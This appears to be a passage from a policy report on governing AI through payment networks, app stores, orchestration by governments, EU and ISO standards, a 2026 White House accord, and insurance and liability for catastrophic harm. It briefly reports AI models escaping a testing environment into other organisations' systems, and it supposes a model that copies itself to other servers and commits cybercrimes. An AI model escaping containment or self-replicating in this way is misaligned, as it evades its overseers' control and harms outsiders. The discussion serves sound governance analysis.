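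Apple negotiated in private. It later told senators in a letter that X had largely fixed its violations but that Grok's first revised version had not. Apple rejected that version and warned xAI that it could remove the app (MacTech, *Apple threatened to remove Grok from the App Store over sexualized deepfakes*, 2026). It accepted a later version, and Grok stayed in the store throughout. Sherman notes that both stores still offered Grok in December.

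Apple's threat made xAI change Grok, and few private rules in this field have made a frontier developer change a product. It is less clear how much the change protected people, because users could easily get around some of the new restrictions, according to MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026). Apple also treated xAI more patiently than the small developers whose accounts it closed. Removing Grok would have angered many more customers, and people could still have used it through a web browser.

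### Vague rules and no appeal

A company that can cut off abusive services without going to court can also cut off lawful ones. In its complaint, the ACLU argues that Mastercard's adult-content policy does this because it is vague. Sites may not offer, or appear to offer, anything that is illegal or "otherwise violates" Mastercard's standards, and the policy does not define what is allowed. Platforms that fear losing card payments therefore remove lawful material. In a survey of 105 people who make adult content, cited in the complaint, 90 per cent said the policy had harmed them, for example through closed accounts or interrupted payments.

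Mastercard has defended the policy as a way to prevent trafficking, sexual exploitation and child abuse. The ACLU replies that criminal law already covers these crimes and that Mastercard has shown no benefit that would justify the harm to lawful businesses.

The dispute became more widely known in July 2025 because of video games. Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, had urged payment companies to stop serving stores that sold games about rape and incest. Steam, the largest store for computer games, removed hundreds of titles. Itch.io, a much smaller store used by students and independent artists, hid all its adult games from search while it worked out what the payment companies would accept.

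One hidden game was *Consume Me*, an award-winning autobiographical work about a teenager with an eating disorder. Naomi Clark, who chairs New York University's game design department and advised on the game, calls the situation an "extralegal mess with no accountability or transparency" in 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games*. Clark also defends Itch.io, which had to respond quickly with a small team and could not have survived without card payments.

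Mastercard answered in August that it had not reviewed any game or required any restrictions, and that it allowed all lawful purchases. Valve, the company behind Steam, replied that Mastercard had refused to speak to it directly. Valve said that payment processors had rejected its policy of selling legal games and had pointed to a Mastercard rule against transactions that could damage the brand. Both accounts could be true, because Mastercard can write a broad rule that doesn't mention games, and a cautious processor can then apply it to games that Mastercard might have accepted. The game's creator has no contract with either company and nobody to appeal to.

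The same uncertainty affects other lawful content. Fansly, a subscription site for adult creators, effectively banned furries, who dress as or draw animal characters with human traits. It said payment processors had classed some of this content as simulated bestiality, according to 404 Media's *Massive Creator Platform Fansly Bans Furries*.

These objections are weaker for tools that digitally undress real people, because the victims can be identified and laws increasingly forbid the images. A payment company could write a narrow rule against such tools, publish it and give accused sites a chance to reply. But Civitai's payment processors demanded that it remove all sexual content, including lawful pictures of imaginary adults.

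### Which AI activities can these companies stop?

A company can withdraw only a service that the offender uses, and the offender's alternatives determine how much the withdrawal hurts:

| AI activity | Service it depends on | Likely alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Face-swap app for phones | App store listing and payments | A website, or a new app under another name |
| Website selling AI images | Card payments | Gift cards or cryptocurrency, with fewer customers |
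| Model offered for download | A hosting site | Another host or direct file-sharing |
| Frontier developer's chatbot | Card payments and app stores | Access through a browser; bank transfers |
| Frontier developer's sales to large companies | Neither cards nor app stores | Invoices and bank transfers are already normal |
| Developer's own use of an unreleased model | None of these | None needed |

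Payment networks, app stores and hosts have the most influence over consumer services that need easy payment or a place in an app store, especially small businesses, such as Civitai, that cannot survive long without such access.

A card network could in theory require frontier developers to hold a safety certificate, much as Mastercard requires adult sites to register. The threat of losing card payments would matter to a developer with millions of paying subscribers. But if the network cut the developer off, banks and processors would lose a valuable customer, and Google would have to apply any similar app-store rule to its own Gemini app. These companies also have little experience judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Apple's reviewers could discover Grok's fault by asking it for a picture, but many dangerous abilities appear only in long tests by specialists.

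A developer that uses a new model for its own research has no subscribers to bill and no app to submit for review. When some of Anthropic's models escaped from a testing environment and entered other organisations' systems, there was no purchase or download for a payment network, app store or host to block.

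## What is orchestration, and are governments using it for AI?

Mexico's environment ministry practised orchestration when it rewarded forest owners for joining the FSC, a private scheme it could not command. Several government schemes for AI look similar, though not all fit the theory.

### Four ways to govern

Orchestration involves three parties. The orchestrator is the government or international organisation that wants to change some conduct, the target is whoever has to change it, and the intermediary is the body through which the orchestrator tries to influence the target. In Mexico these were the ministry, the forest owners and the FSC.

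Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, in *International Organizations as Orchestrators*, distinguish orchestration from three other modes of governance. A governor can deal with the target directly or through an intermediary, and it can have hard control, backed by binding authority, or only soft influence. Suppose a government wants AI developers to test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon:

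| | Hard control | Soft influence |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct** | Hierarchy: a law requires the tests, and government inspectors check them | Collaboration: the government persuades developers to promise the tests |
| **Indirect** | Delegation: the government authorises a testing body and can revoke that authority | Orchestration: the government funds or endorses an independent testing body that shares its aims |

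An orchestrated intermediary has its own authority, so the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) would have kept its label and customers even if the Mexican ministry had lost interest.

Delegation and orchestration are harder to distinguish in practice. Abbott and colleagues point out that governments rarely cancel weapons contracts, even after long delays, because few other companies could do the work. A government that cannot realistically dismiss its contractor has to persuade it instead. Few organisations can test frontier models either, so a government that licensed these evaluators might have little more control over them than one that only funded them.

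### How the UN supported a reporting standard

Two American non-profit organisations, Ceres and the Tellus Institute, started the Global Reporting Initiative (GRI), which sets standards for companies' social and environmental reports, in 1997. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) wanted companies to publish such reports but had no power to make them do so, and it supported the GRI with all five of the main techniques of orchestration:

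| Technique | What an orchestrator does | What UNEP did |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Draws attention to a problem and suggests a way to deal with it | Promoted environmental reporting by companies from the early 1990s |
| Convening | Brings possible partners together | Joined the GRI's early steering committee and helped attract participants from outside the United States |
| Assistance | Provides money, staff or expertise | Helped the GRI obtain money from the United Nations Foundation |
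| Endorsement | Lends its name to the intermediary | Backed the GRI's launch as an independent body at the UN's headquarters in 2002 |
| Coordination | Fits the work of several bodies together | Supported a group of tour operators that wrote reporting guidance for their industry with the GRI |

UNEP described itself as an international catalyst for the GRI, according to *International regulation without international government*. That is fair, because the idea and much of the work came from others. KPMG's surveys have found that roughly three-quarters of the world's 250 largest companies use the GRI's standards.

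UNEP's support could not give the GRI new powers. The GRI does not check reports, and a company can follow its standards without cutting its emissions. For example, a paint factory could truthfully report 98 tonnes of solvent vapour and emit the same amount the next year. The growth in reporting is therefore evidence that orchestration can spread a practice, but not that it reduced pollution.

UNEP's methods were facilitative, meaning they relied on support and persuasion. Directive orchestration instead uses legal authority to attach conditions to a benefit. For example, the European Commission accepts a private certificate as proof of compliance with the EU's renewable energy law only if the certification scheme meets the Commission's criteria. A scheme can refuse to apply, but its members then cannot use its certificates to prove compliance.

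Abbott and Snidal argue that governments and international organisations use both kinds too little, which they call the orchestration deficit. Without public support, good private schemes may stay small, while weak ones compete with them for members. AI has a similar problem. A company that wants to show that its AI is safe can choose among ISO/IEC 42001, CertifAIEd, AIUC-1 and other schemes, and buyers get little official help in working out which ones address the risks they care about.

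### When governments orchestrate

UNEP had little choice but to orchestrate. A national government can often pass a law or license an agent instead. Abbott and colleagues set out several conditions that make orchestration more likely.

A governor may turn to orchestration because it needs others' approval for anything formal, whereas an informal arrangement can be running before opponents can block it. The World Health Organization, for example, worked with new networks that spread information about disease outbreaks, although some member states wanted to remain the only official source for their own territory. By the time these states became aware of the networks, the networks had proved useful against the SARS epidemic, and the states accepted them.

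A government that wants credit for a policy also has a political reason to keep the intermediary close, while one that wants to avoid blame has reason to keep its distance. Abbott and colleagues also expect governments to reserve hard control for the issues they care about most, because paying agents, watching them and sometimes punishing them usually costs more than working with volunteers.

Whether orchestration is suitable can depend on the task. It suits work that requires independence, since people are more likely to trust an inspector whose findings the government cannot dictate. But it tends to fail when the work could seriously harm the intermediary. Abbott and colleagues give the example of mercenary commanders in Renaissance Italy, whose employers could not make them fight battles that threatened their livelihoods and lives. An AI evaluator that has to publish a damaging report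 about its largest client faces a milder version of this problem. Official praise will not replace the income it loses if the client dismisses it, so the evaluator also needs money from another source or a law that prevents the dismissal.

### Competence against control

A government that delegates can choose the most skilled agent and control it through pay, monitoring and the threat of dismissal. An orchestrator lacks that control, so it has to look first for a partner that shares its goals, who may not be good at the job. Abbott and colleagues describe foreign donors in Kosovo after the war who supported multi-ethnic groups working for reconciliation. These groups were willing partners, but both sides despised them for refusing to take a side, so they achieved little.

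Strengthening a weak partner can make it less dependent on the orchestrator. After the EU created its single market in 1992, several governments helped their largest banks grow to protect them from foreign takeovers. The banks became international and depended less on their home countries. Many later lobbied for Europe to take over bank supervision from the national authorities that had helped them.

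Tighter control also has a drawback, because people would have little reason to trust an AI evaluator's conclusions if a government could rewrite them. A government gives up some competence or some control whichever mode it chooses.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. The accord consists of a page of text and a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it asks of companies that train and deploy frontier models:

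- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should make sure that their models do not hack into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
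- An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord is close to a management-system standard. It requires a company to have controls and to check them, but it sets no level of danger at which the company must stop, and it has no penalties. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", and that the companies were already doing some of what it requires or had promised to.

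Meta, one of the pact's targets, largely wrote its rules. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, began to think about the pact at a state dinner the week before. He then circulated a draft, which Nvidia's Jensen Huang and administration officials reportedly helped to shape, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). The leaders of Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed to the accord, but neither company signed. This matters because both develop AI models and supply much of the computing power other developers depend on.

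The accord also does not define who counts as an auditor. Desai, whose firm sells such audits, objects that the accord does not specify what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could keep its promise by hiring specialists with access to its model's weights or by hiring a firm that reads its policies for a week.

### What has followed the accord

In October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It is to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The task force met the six signatories on 3 December and agreed deadlines with them. By the end of 2026 each company is to set up its own safety-monitoring team,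 hire an outside auditor and publish a timetable for its technical controls. By the end of January 2027 it should have adopted minimum standards for those controls, and it will try to have independent board members check whether it is complying with the accord.

Dates make the promises easier to check, since anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are still voluntary and that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, commits the companies only to "aim" for the board meeting.

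In orchestration theory, the accord counts as collaboration because the government dealt directly with the companies whose conduct it wanted to change and persuaded them to make promises. The auditors could become intermediaries, but so far the companies choose them, and the accord includes no promise of public money or official endorsement for them. The task force could turn this into orchestration by publishing criteria for independence and access, endorsing the evaluators that meet them, and announcing which developers have hired one.

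Abbott and colleagues would expect a government to want hard control over something it considers this important. Trump said on the day of the signing that AI would be "bigger than the industrial revolution", but also promised never to stifle its growth. The administration's dislike of regulation therefore probably explains the choice better than any lack of power. The accord also needed no vote in Congress. The government can put pressure on developers, as it showed when the Pentagon excluded Anthropic from defence work. But it used that power to remove a developer's safety limits, and the accord does not make government contracts depend on an audit.

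### European standards: delegation with a weak threat

The EU's AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Harmonised standards are meant to turn these requirements into technical detail. In *European standardization in flux*, Hennessy and Mügge follow the process from the Commission's request to the finished standard. In May 2023 the Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, drafts the standards with more than 1,000 experts. Consultants then compare the drafts with the law. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

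A standard gains its legal effect, called a presumption of conformity, only when it is cited. If the maker of the hiring software follows a cited standard on data quality, the authorities must presume that the software meets the requirements the standard covers, unless they have evidence that it doesn't. A competitor can ignore the standard but must show compliance another way.

Hennessy and Mügge classify this arrangement as delegation, because a 2012 EU regulation gives CEN, CENELEC and the telecommunications body ETSI exclusive authority to write these standards, and the EU could withdraw that authority. The Commission also pays part of their budgets and can refuse to cite a standard. In 2022, after the Commission complained that some multinationals had too many votes, especially in ETSI, the EU reserved decisions on requested standards for representatives of national standards bodies.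 The AI Act also lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies fail to deliver.

But the Commission would struggle to find 1,000 other experts. The full set of standards was not ready by the original deadline of April 2025. In November 2025 the joint committee had published or was developing 40 standards, and it intended 31 of them to be harmonised standards. That month the Commission proposed postponing the Act's high-risk requirements, partly because the standards were late. A private committee's delays had therefore helped change a public law's timetable, which is more influence than one would expect an agent to have.

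Some of the drafting also involves political judgement. A standard on bias has to address how much unfairness is acceptable, and engineers have no special authority to decide that. The Commission said its officials were following the work much more closely than usual. Two committee members told Hennessy and Mügge that officials had intervened when drafts departed from the Act, though the researchers treat these accounts cautiously because the meetings are confidential.

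### ISO and IEC: real orchestration

The EU has much less control over ISO and IEC. Their joint AI committee had 82 standards published or in development in November 2025, and about 20 of them also appeared in the European work plan. CEN and CENELEC can adopt such standards in Europe, with or without changes. The EU's recognition adds to the standing of ISO and IEC, but they had authority long before the AI Act and could continue their work without that recognition.

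The EU began to promote the idea of "trustworthy AI" in 2019, and the term has since spread to ISO's work. This is orchestration, but soft influence has limits. The EU cannot decide who takes part in ISO and IEC committees. European rules give the European Trade Union Confederation a right to join CEN and CENELEC committees, but some ISO and IEC committees have rejected its requests to participate. ISO and IEC are highly capable intermediaries, but they serve members around the world, including the United States and China, and only some share the EU's goals.

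### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The 2023 request for standards covers high-risk uses, so it largely leaves out the training of frontier models. The AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, and a code of practice explains how developers can meet them. The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, and about 1,000 people and organisations took part. The experts published the final text in July 2025, a little over two months late. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the most capable models and requires developers to assess severe risks, report serious incidents and, with some exceptions, bring in independent evaluators.

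Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the French developer Mistral signed in 2025, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Signatories can use the code to demonstrate compliance with the Act until a harmonised standard exists, whereas Meta has to show by other means that it meets the same legal duties. The code gives no presumption of conformity, so it has less legal effect than a cited standard. But the Act gave the Commission power to enforce the underlying duties from August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

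The code therefore combines two modes. The drafting was close to delegation, because the AI Office chose the experts, gave them a defined task and could have rejected their text. The experts were free to disagree with the Commission but had no independent authority. Now that the drafting is over, the Commission deals with developers directly and can fine them, which is hierarchy. Developers that decline to sign the code must still comply with the law behind it.

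### The OECD reporting framework

In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large democracies, started the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The G7 has no inspectors and hardly any staff, so it asked the OECD to find out what companies were doing about the code. The OECD launched a reporting framework in February 2025. Companies answer a questionnaire on subjects such as how they identify risks, secure their systems and deal with incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers.

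In this case, the G7 orchestrates the OECD, which already had its own staff, members and experience of comparing countries' policies. All seven governments belong to the OECD, but they cannot command an organisation with 38 members. The OECD's relationship with the companies is collaboration, because it can only invite them to report.

Participation is modest. The first reports appeared in April 2025, and an OECD analysis that September covered 20 organisations. These included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as telephone companies and small firms that do not train frontier models, but not Meta or xAI. The OECD does not verify the reports, so a careless developer that writes well can look as good as a careful one. A developer that does not take part loses little apart from some goodwill with the G7.

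### How the cases compare

Soft influence works best when the intermediary can do the job and wants to, and when the governor has something to offer that it could also withhold. The cases differ on all three points:

| Case | Mode | Can the intermediary do the job? | Does it share the governor's goals? | What can the governor withhold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Collaboration | A few evaluators could, but the accord requires no qualifications | Uncertain, because developers choose the auditors | Nothing under the accord; government contracts in principle |
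| CEN and CENELEC | Delegation | Yes on technical questions, though slowly; less so on fundamental rights | Partly; industry has a strong presence | Citation, money and legal authority |
| ISO and IEC | Orchestration | Yes on technical questions | Partly; their members have many different aims | European recognition, which they could manage without |
| EU code of practice | Delegated drafting, then hierarchy | Yes; the experts produced a usable text | Largely | Approval of the text; developers that break the law face fines |
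| OECD framework | Orchestration of the OECD, then collaboration with companies | It can collect and publish answers but not inspect | Yes | Political support from the G7 |

Governments most clearly use orchestration where they have the least power over AI developers. The EU has backed private rules with law where it expects to change what developers do.

### Appearing to act, or preparing to

Critics object that soft methods let a government look busy while it avoids a harder decision. Abbott and colleagues accept that orchestration becomes "whitewashing", or pretending to govern, if the available intermediaries cannot contribute anything useful. *International Organizations as Orchestrators* also finds that states often welcome orchestration because it does not require them to create strong institutions, and this same feature could appeal to a government that does not want to regulate.

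The timing of the White House accord supports this suspicion. Trump signed it five weeks before the midterm elections, when 73 per cent of respondents in a national poll worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The accord gave the president something to show these voters without imposing any new legal duty on companies. This does not prove the signatories were insincere, and the December deadlines suggest the task force wants at least some visible results.

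Abbott and colleagues answer that even weak orchestration may be better than the realistic alternative, which is often no governance. This is a good defence of the OECD framework, because the G7 cannot pass laws for developers. It works less well for the accord. Congress could require audits, as Illinois already has, so being better than no governance is not enough to justify the accord.

A stronger reply is that voluntary schemes build skills and methods that law can later use. For example, when the EU made sustainability reporting compulsory for many companies, the body that drafted its reporting standards worked with the GRI and drew on the GRI's two decades of experience. Companies already had staff who knew how to collect the figures. The EU has since reduced the number of companies that have to report, so the law has proved less secure than the private standard it drew on.

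The accord could develop the same way, because its text says it may eventually make sense to turn the four steps into law. But the GRI's standards were public, and lawmakers could read thousands of reports that followed them, whereas the accord's auditors report to a committee of each company's board. If the companies also publish what their auditors tested, what access the auditors had and what they could not assess, Illinois could learn from this before its own audit requirement begins in 2028. Otherwise, the auditors will gain experience, but lawmakers will learn very little.

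## Why does market demand protect outsiders poorly against catastrophe?

Most of the rules described so far are voluntary, so a developer will accept an expensive one only if customers, investors or insurers make it worthwhile. They may not do so when the rule guards against a rare disaster that would mostly harm other people.

Suppose a developer has $30 billion that courts could seize to pay damages, and is considering a safeguard that would cost $200 million a year. The safeguard would cut the yearly chance of the developer's model causing $1 trillion of harm from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent.

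| Effect of the safeguard | Calculation | Average value per year |
|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided | 0.1% × $1 trillion | $1 billion |
| Damages the developer avoids paying | 0.1% × $30 billion | $30 million |
| Extra sales to cautious customers | Assumed | $20 million |
| Cost | Assumed | $200 million |

Suppose a developer could spend $200 million to spare society $1 billion of expected harm a year. If the developer would gain only $50 million from doing so, it would decline. Economists use the term "externality" for harm that a company causes but does not pay for.

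The argument that markets will fail in this way rests on five claims:

- Buyers pay mainly for their own safety.
- Most of the harm from a catastrophe falls on other people.
- A company cannot pay more in damages than it owns.
- Rare failures teach the market too late.
- Companies outside a voluntary scheme can cause the same harm.

### Would customers pay for the safeguard?

Customers notice when a model invents facts or deletes their files, and a developer that fixes such faults wins business. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) therefore expects competition to deal with many of these accidents. Trout works for AIUC, which insures AI agents.

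Competition does much less to prevent accidents that harm outsiders. In one of Trout's examples, a model still in testing copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. The victims may never have bought anything from the developer.

Business customers could be among the victims, which gives them some reason to pay. If a bank stood to suffer a thousandth of the $1 trillion loss, the safeguard would be worth $1 million a year to it, and the developer would need 200 such banks to cover the cost. But each bank would be protected whether or not it contributed, so each would prefer to let the others pay. Switching to a safer developer would not protect the bank, because the model it stopped using could still cause the disaster. The largest customers could sign a joint contract, as clothing brands did after Rana Plaza, but they would have to organise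 it before a disaster.

A government has a better reason to pay for a safeguard, since its citizens would bear much of the harm. It could buy only from developers that adopt it, but the contract would have to be large enough. If a developer earned $50 million a year in profit from a government contract, the threat of losing it would raise the benefit of the safeguard to $100 million, still half the cost. Several governments together could offer enough, but they would also have to want the safeguard, and the Pentagon has used its buying power to remove a developer's limits.

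### Would investors demand it?

A company that lacks the assets to compensate its victims is called judgment-proof. Trout concluded in 2025 that the largest technology companies could pay a $20 billion claim without going bankrupt, but many AI start-ups could not. The leading start-ups have grown much larger since then. Anthropic could go public at a valuation of more than $1 trillion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Victims could not collect that sum, because much of a company's market value would probably vanish after a disaster.

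But shareholders' losses are a serious objection to the example. If a catastrophe would wipe out a company worth $1 trillion, the safeguard would save its shareholders $1 billion a year on average, five times what it costs. On the figures above, the developer should buy the safeguard whenever its shareholders expect to lose more than $180 billion in a catastrophe.

The owners may still refuse because they are more worried about falling behind. Suppose the safeguard delays each new model, and the delay adds 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of losing half the company's value to a faster rival. That costs shareholders an average of $1 billion a year, which cancels the gain. Trout considers this race a bigger problem than limited assets, and doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash for accidents. Owners may also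 expect the government to rescue an industry it considers vital.

In a filing before its planned share sale, Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*. It also warned that extra safety testing could affect its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). An investor who reads both warnings could reasonably ask for more testing or for less.

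In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) criticizes the filing for covering little of the risk to everyone else and argues that AI needs a second prospectus. A second prospectus would inform the public, but people who own no shares would still have no vote at the shareholders' meeting.

### Thirty thousand years without an accident

Customers and investors could reward safe developers more easily if they could tell which ones were safe. But when disasters are rare, they can learn little about a developer from its clean record, just as they could learn little from the clean record of one of Hadfield and Clark's private regulators.

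The rule of three gives the highest failure rate that remains plausible, at 95 per cent confidence, after a run of trials with no failures. If a system fails with probability *p* in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n* when *p* is small. The 3,000 trials without a failure in the earlier testing example could therefore rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 1,000.

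Suppose a developer wants to show that the chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000 a year. It needs about 30,000 system-years (3 ÷ 0.0001) without a catastrophe, where a system-year is one system operating for one year. If 50 separate frontier models were in use at any time, collecting that much evidence would take 600 years.

Even 600 years is optimistic, because the calculation assumes a constant failure rate. A model that its developer replaces after six months contributes half a system-year, and its successor may fail in different ways. If earlier models were too weak to break into a power grid, their clean record is little evidence that a model capable of doing so is safe.

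The developer also cannot gather evidence faster by counting customers. If 30,000 companies use the same model for a year, they share its flaws, so they do not provide 30,000 independent trials.

People can learn from smaller failures before a catastrophe. When Anthropic's models escaped from a testing environment in 2026, people did not have to suffer a $1 trillion loss to learn that such escapes were possible. Near misses are the best answer to the learning problem, but they help only if developers report them and if small failures have similar causes to large ones. A new kind of disaster may also occur without a smaller version first.

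### What if a rival causes the disaster?

If six developers each have a 0.2 per cent yearly chance of causing the catastrophe, the chance that at least one does so is about 1.2 per cent. That chance falls to 1.1 per cent if one developer adopts the safeguard, and to 0.6 per cent if all six do. One developer's safeguard is therefore still worth $1 billion a year to society, but a voluntary scheme with one member leaves most of the danger in place. The danger could even grow if customers move to cheaper rivals that skip the safeguard.

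Developers may also share a reputation, as chemical companies did after Bhopal, which gives them some reason to worry about each other's safety. Suppose a catastrophe at any of the six would cost each of them $100 billion in future profits. One developer's safeguard then saves that developer a further $100 million a year, which raises its total benefit to $150 million. The developer still declines, because the safeguard costs $200 million. But the safeguard would also save the other five a total of $500 million, bringing the benefit to all six to $650 million.

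All six would be better off if they made each other adopt it. Trout doubts that they will do this on their own, because competitors distrust each other, disagree about the risks and must be careful not to break competition law. Even if several developers all mean well, when each judges for itself whether a model is safe to release, the one that most underestimates the danger is likely to release first.

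### How insurers regulate their customers

An insurer that has to pay for accidents has its own reason to prevent them. It can inspect customers, charge less for good safeguards, or refuse to cover customers who lack them. Some insurers also fund safety research, as American car insurers do through an institute that develops safer technology and rates how well vehicles protect people in crashes.

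Insurance also creates moral hazard, because customers have less reason to be careful when someone else will pay for their carelessness. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's demands on customers outweigh this effect. Trout notes that critics have found insurers underpricing risk to win customers and encouraging them to comply superficially or hide information to avoid liability.

Insurance has worked in some industries where companies could escape their debts through bankruptcy. Trout cites a study by the economist Judson Boomhower of a Texas rule that made oil and gas producers obtain financial guarantees for environmental damage. About 6 per cent of producers left the market almost immediately, and they had worse environmental records than those that stayed. Environmental results then improved sharply. But regulators had plenty of experience with leaking wells, while an AI insurer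 would have to price disasters that have never happened.

Insurers do price some rare disasters. Trout finds that they handle nuclear accidents fairly well because they know roughly what could go wrong, even if they are unsure how likely it is. But the attacks of 11 September 2001 and business closures during the Covid pandemic caught them unprepared. A frontier model could cause a disaster that insurers anticipate or one that they don't.

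Available insurance cover is also limited. Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of commercial insurance. Suppose the developer in the example had a $20 billion policy that paid victims after its own $30 billion ran out. An insurer that could measure the safeguard's effect perfectly would cut the premium by about $20 million a year. The developer's benefit would rise from $50 million to $70 million, far short of $200 million. The developer would also have no financial reason to buy this policy, because it would cover only damages the company could not have paid anyway.

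### AI insurance in 2026

Until recently, most business insurance did not mention AI, so it may have covered AI accidents without charging for them. Insurers call this "silent AI". In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American policies and is unrelated to the ISO that publishes management standards, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. According to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons 2026), the broadest exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and harms such as libel if they arise from generative AI.

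Insurers are filing more requests with state regulators for permission to use these exclusions, according to the insurance lawyer Alana McMullin in Jergler (2026), *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*. In September most insurers' policies still did not mention AI, according to Rosanes (2026), *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*. Erin Kenneally says in Hinton (2026), *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, that new cover is growing more slowly than exclusions, although Kenneally's company sells evidence to insurers and benefits from their uncertainty.

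An insurer that excludes a harm has no financial reason to prevent it. A customer without cover may become more careful, since it would have to pay for an accident itself. But if it cannot pay, its victims are worse off.

John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty". He also noted that there had been very few claims so far, Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*. Marsh earns money by arranging insurance, so it wants insurers to keep offering cover. But there would also be few claims so far if the main danger were rare and large.

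Insurers are right to worry about large losses. They normally make money because only a few customers have an accident each year, but a flaw in a widely used model could affect thousands of customers at once. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report that three companies' models account for more than 80 per cent of deployments. They also find that the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every four months, so past claims quickly become a poor guide to future ones. They suggest that insurers set prices by testing agents' performance instead of waiting for claims.

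Trout and colleagues, who include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and insurers, believe that insurers could offer AI insurance policies worth billions of dollars by 2030 if they cooperate. For now, they recommend excluding losses that insurers cannot yet handle, such as those caused by failures at the company that supplies the underlying model. A company that makes an AI legal assistant could therefore insure itself against its own mistakes, but not against a flaw in the frontier model the assistant runs on.

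The developers face the same shortage. *Too big to be insured?* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage". The company's policies did not fully cover even a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Insurance Business, 2026). That settlement is less than a six-hundredth of the harm in the example.

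### What would the law have to add?

Everyone who might demand the safeguard relies on public law to some extent:

| Who might demand it | Law they rely on now | What new law could add |
|---|---|---|
| Business customers | Contract law | Clear permission for competitors to agree on joint safety terms |
| Government buyers | Public purchasing rules | A requirement that suppliers pass a safety audit |
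| Investors | Laws that make companies disclose risks before a public share sale | Disclosure of risks to the public as well |
| Rival developers | Competition law, which limits what they may agree | An exemption for safety rules and a duty to join a common scheme |
| Insurers | Liability law, which decides when victims can claim | Wider liability or compulsory cover |

Insurers depend on the law most directly. If victims cannot win damages in court, a liability insurer pays nothing and has no reason to demand safeguards.

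Trout favours strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it took reasonable care. Under the more common negligence rule, courts often compare a company's conduct with normal practice in its industry, so a single insurer for the whole industry could reduce its payouts by keeping normal practice lax. Strict liability would remove that incentive.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed a way to deal with harms too large for any company to compensate. If a model causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages for the larger risk, so the developer would pay while it still had money. But the court would have to estimate how close the accident came to being a catastrophe, and the proposal would not help if a disaster happened without any earlier near misses.

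Lawmakers could also make insurance compulsory, but Trout argues that whether this helped would depend on the details. If the law required many AI companies to hold policies of about $100 million, insurers would compete on price and wait to learn about the risk from claims. The largest companies would insure themselves through their own subsidiaries. Trout would prefer to require a few leading developers to buy much larger policies against catastrophes, and to ban them from buying these from their own subsidiaries. This would encourage them to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, as American nuclear operators have done.

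A $20 billion policy would still leave $950 billion of the harm in the example uncompensated. A compulsory mutual would help mainly because it could make all six developers adopt the safeguard, which would protect their shared reputation and be worth far more to them together than it costs. Developers could not avoid the mutual's rules by leaving, because they would need its insurance to operate. But they would own the mutual, and if they feared falling behind foreign rivals more than they feared a catastrophe, they could vote for weak rules.

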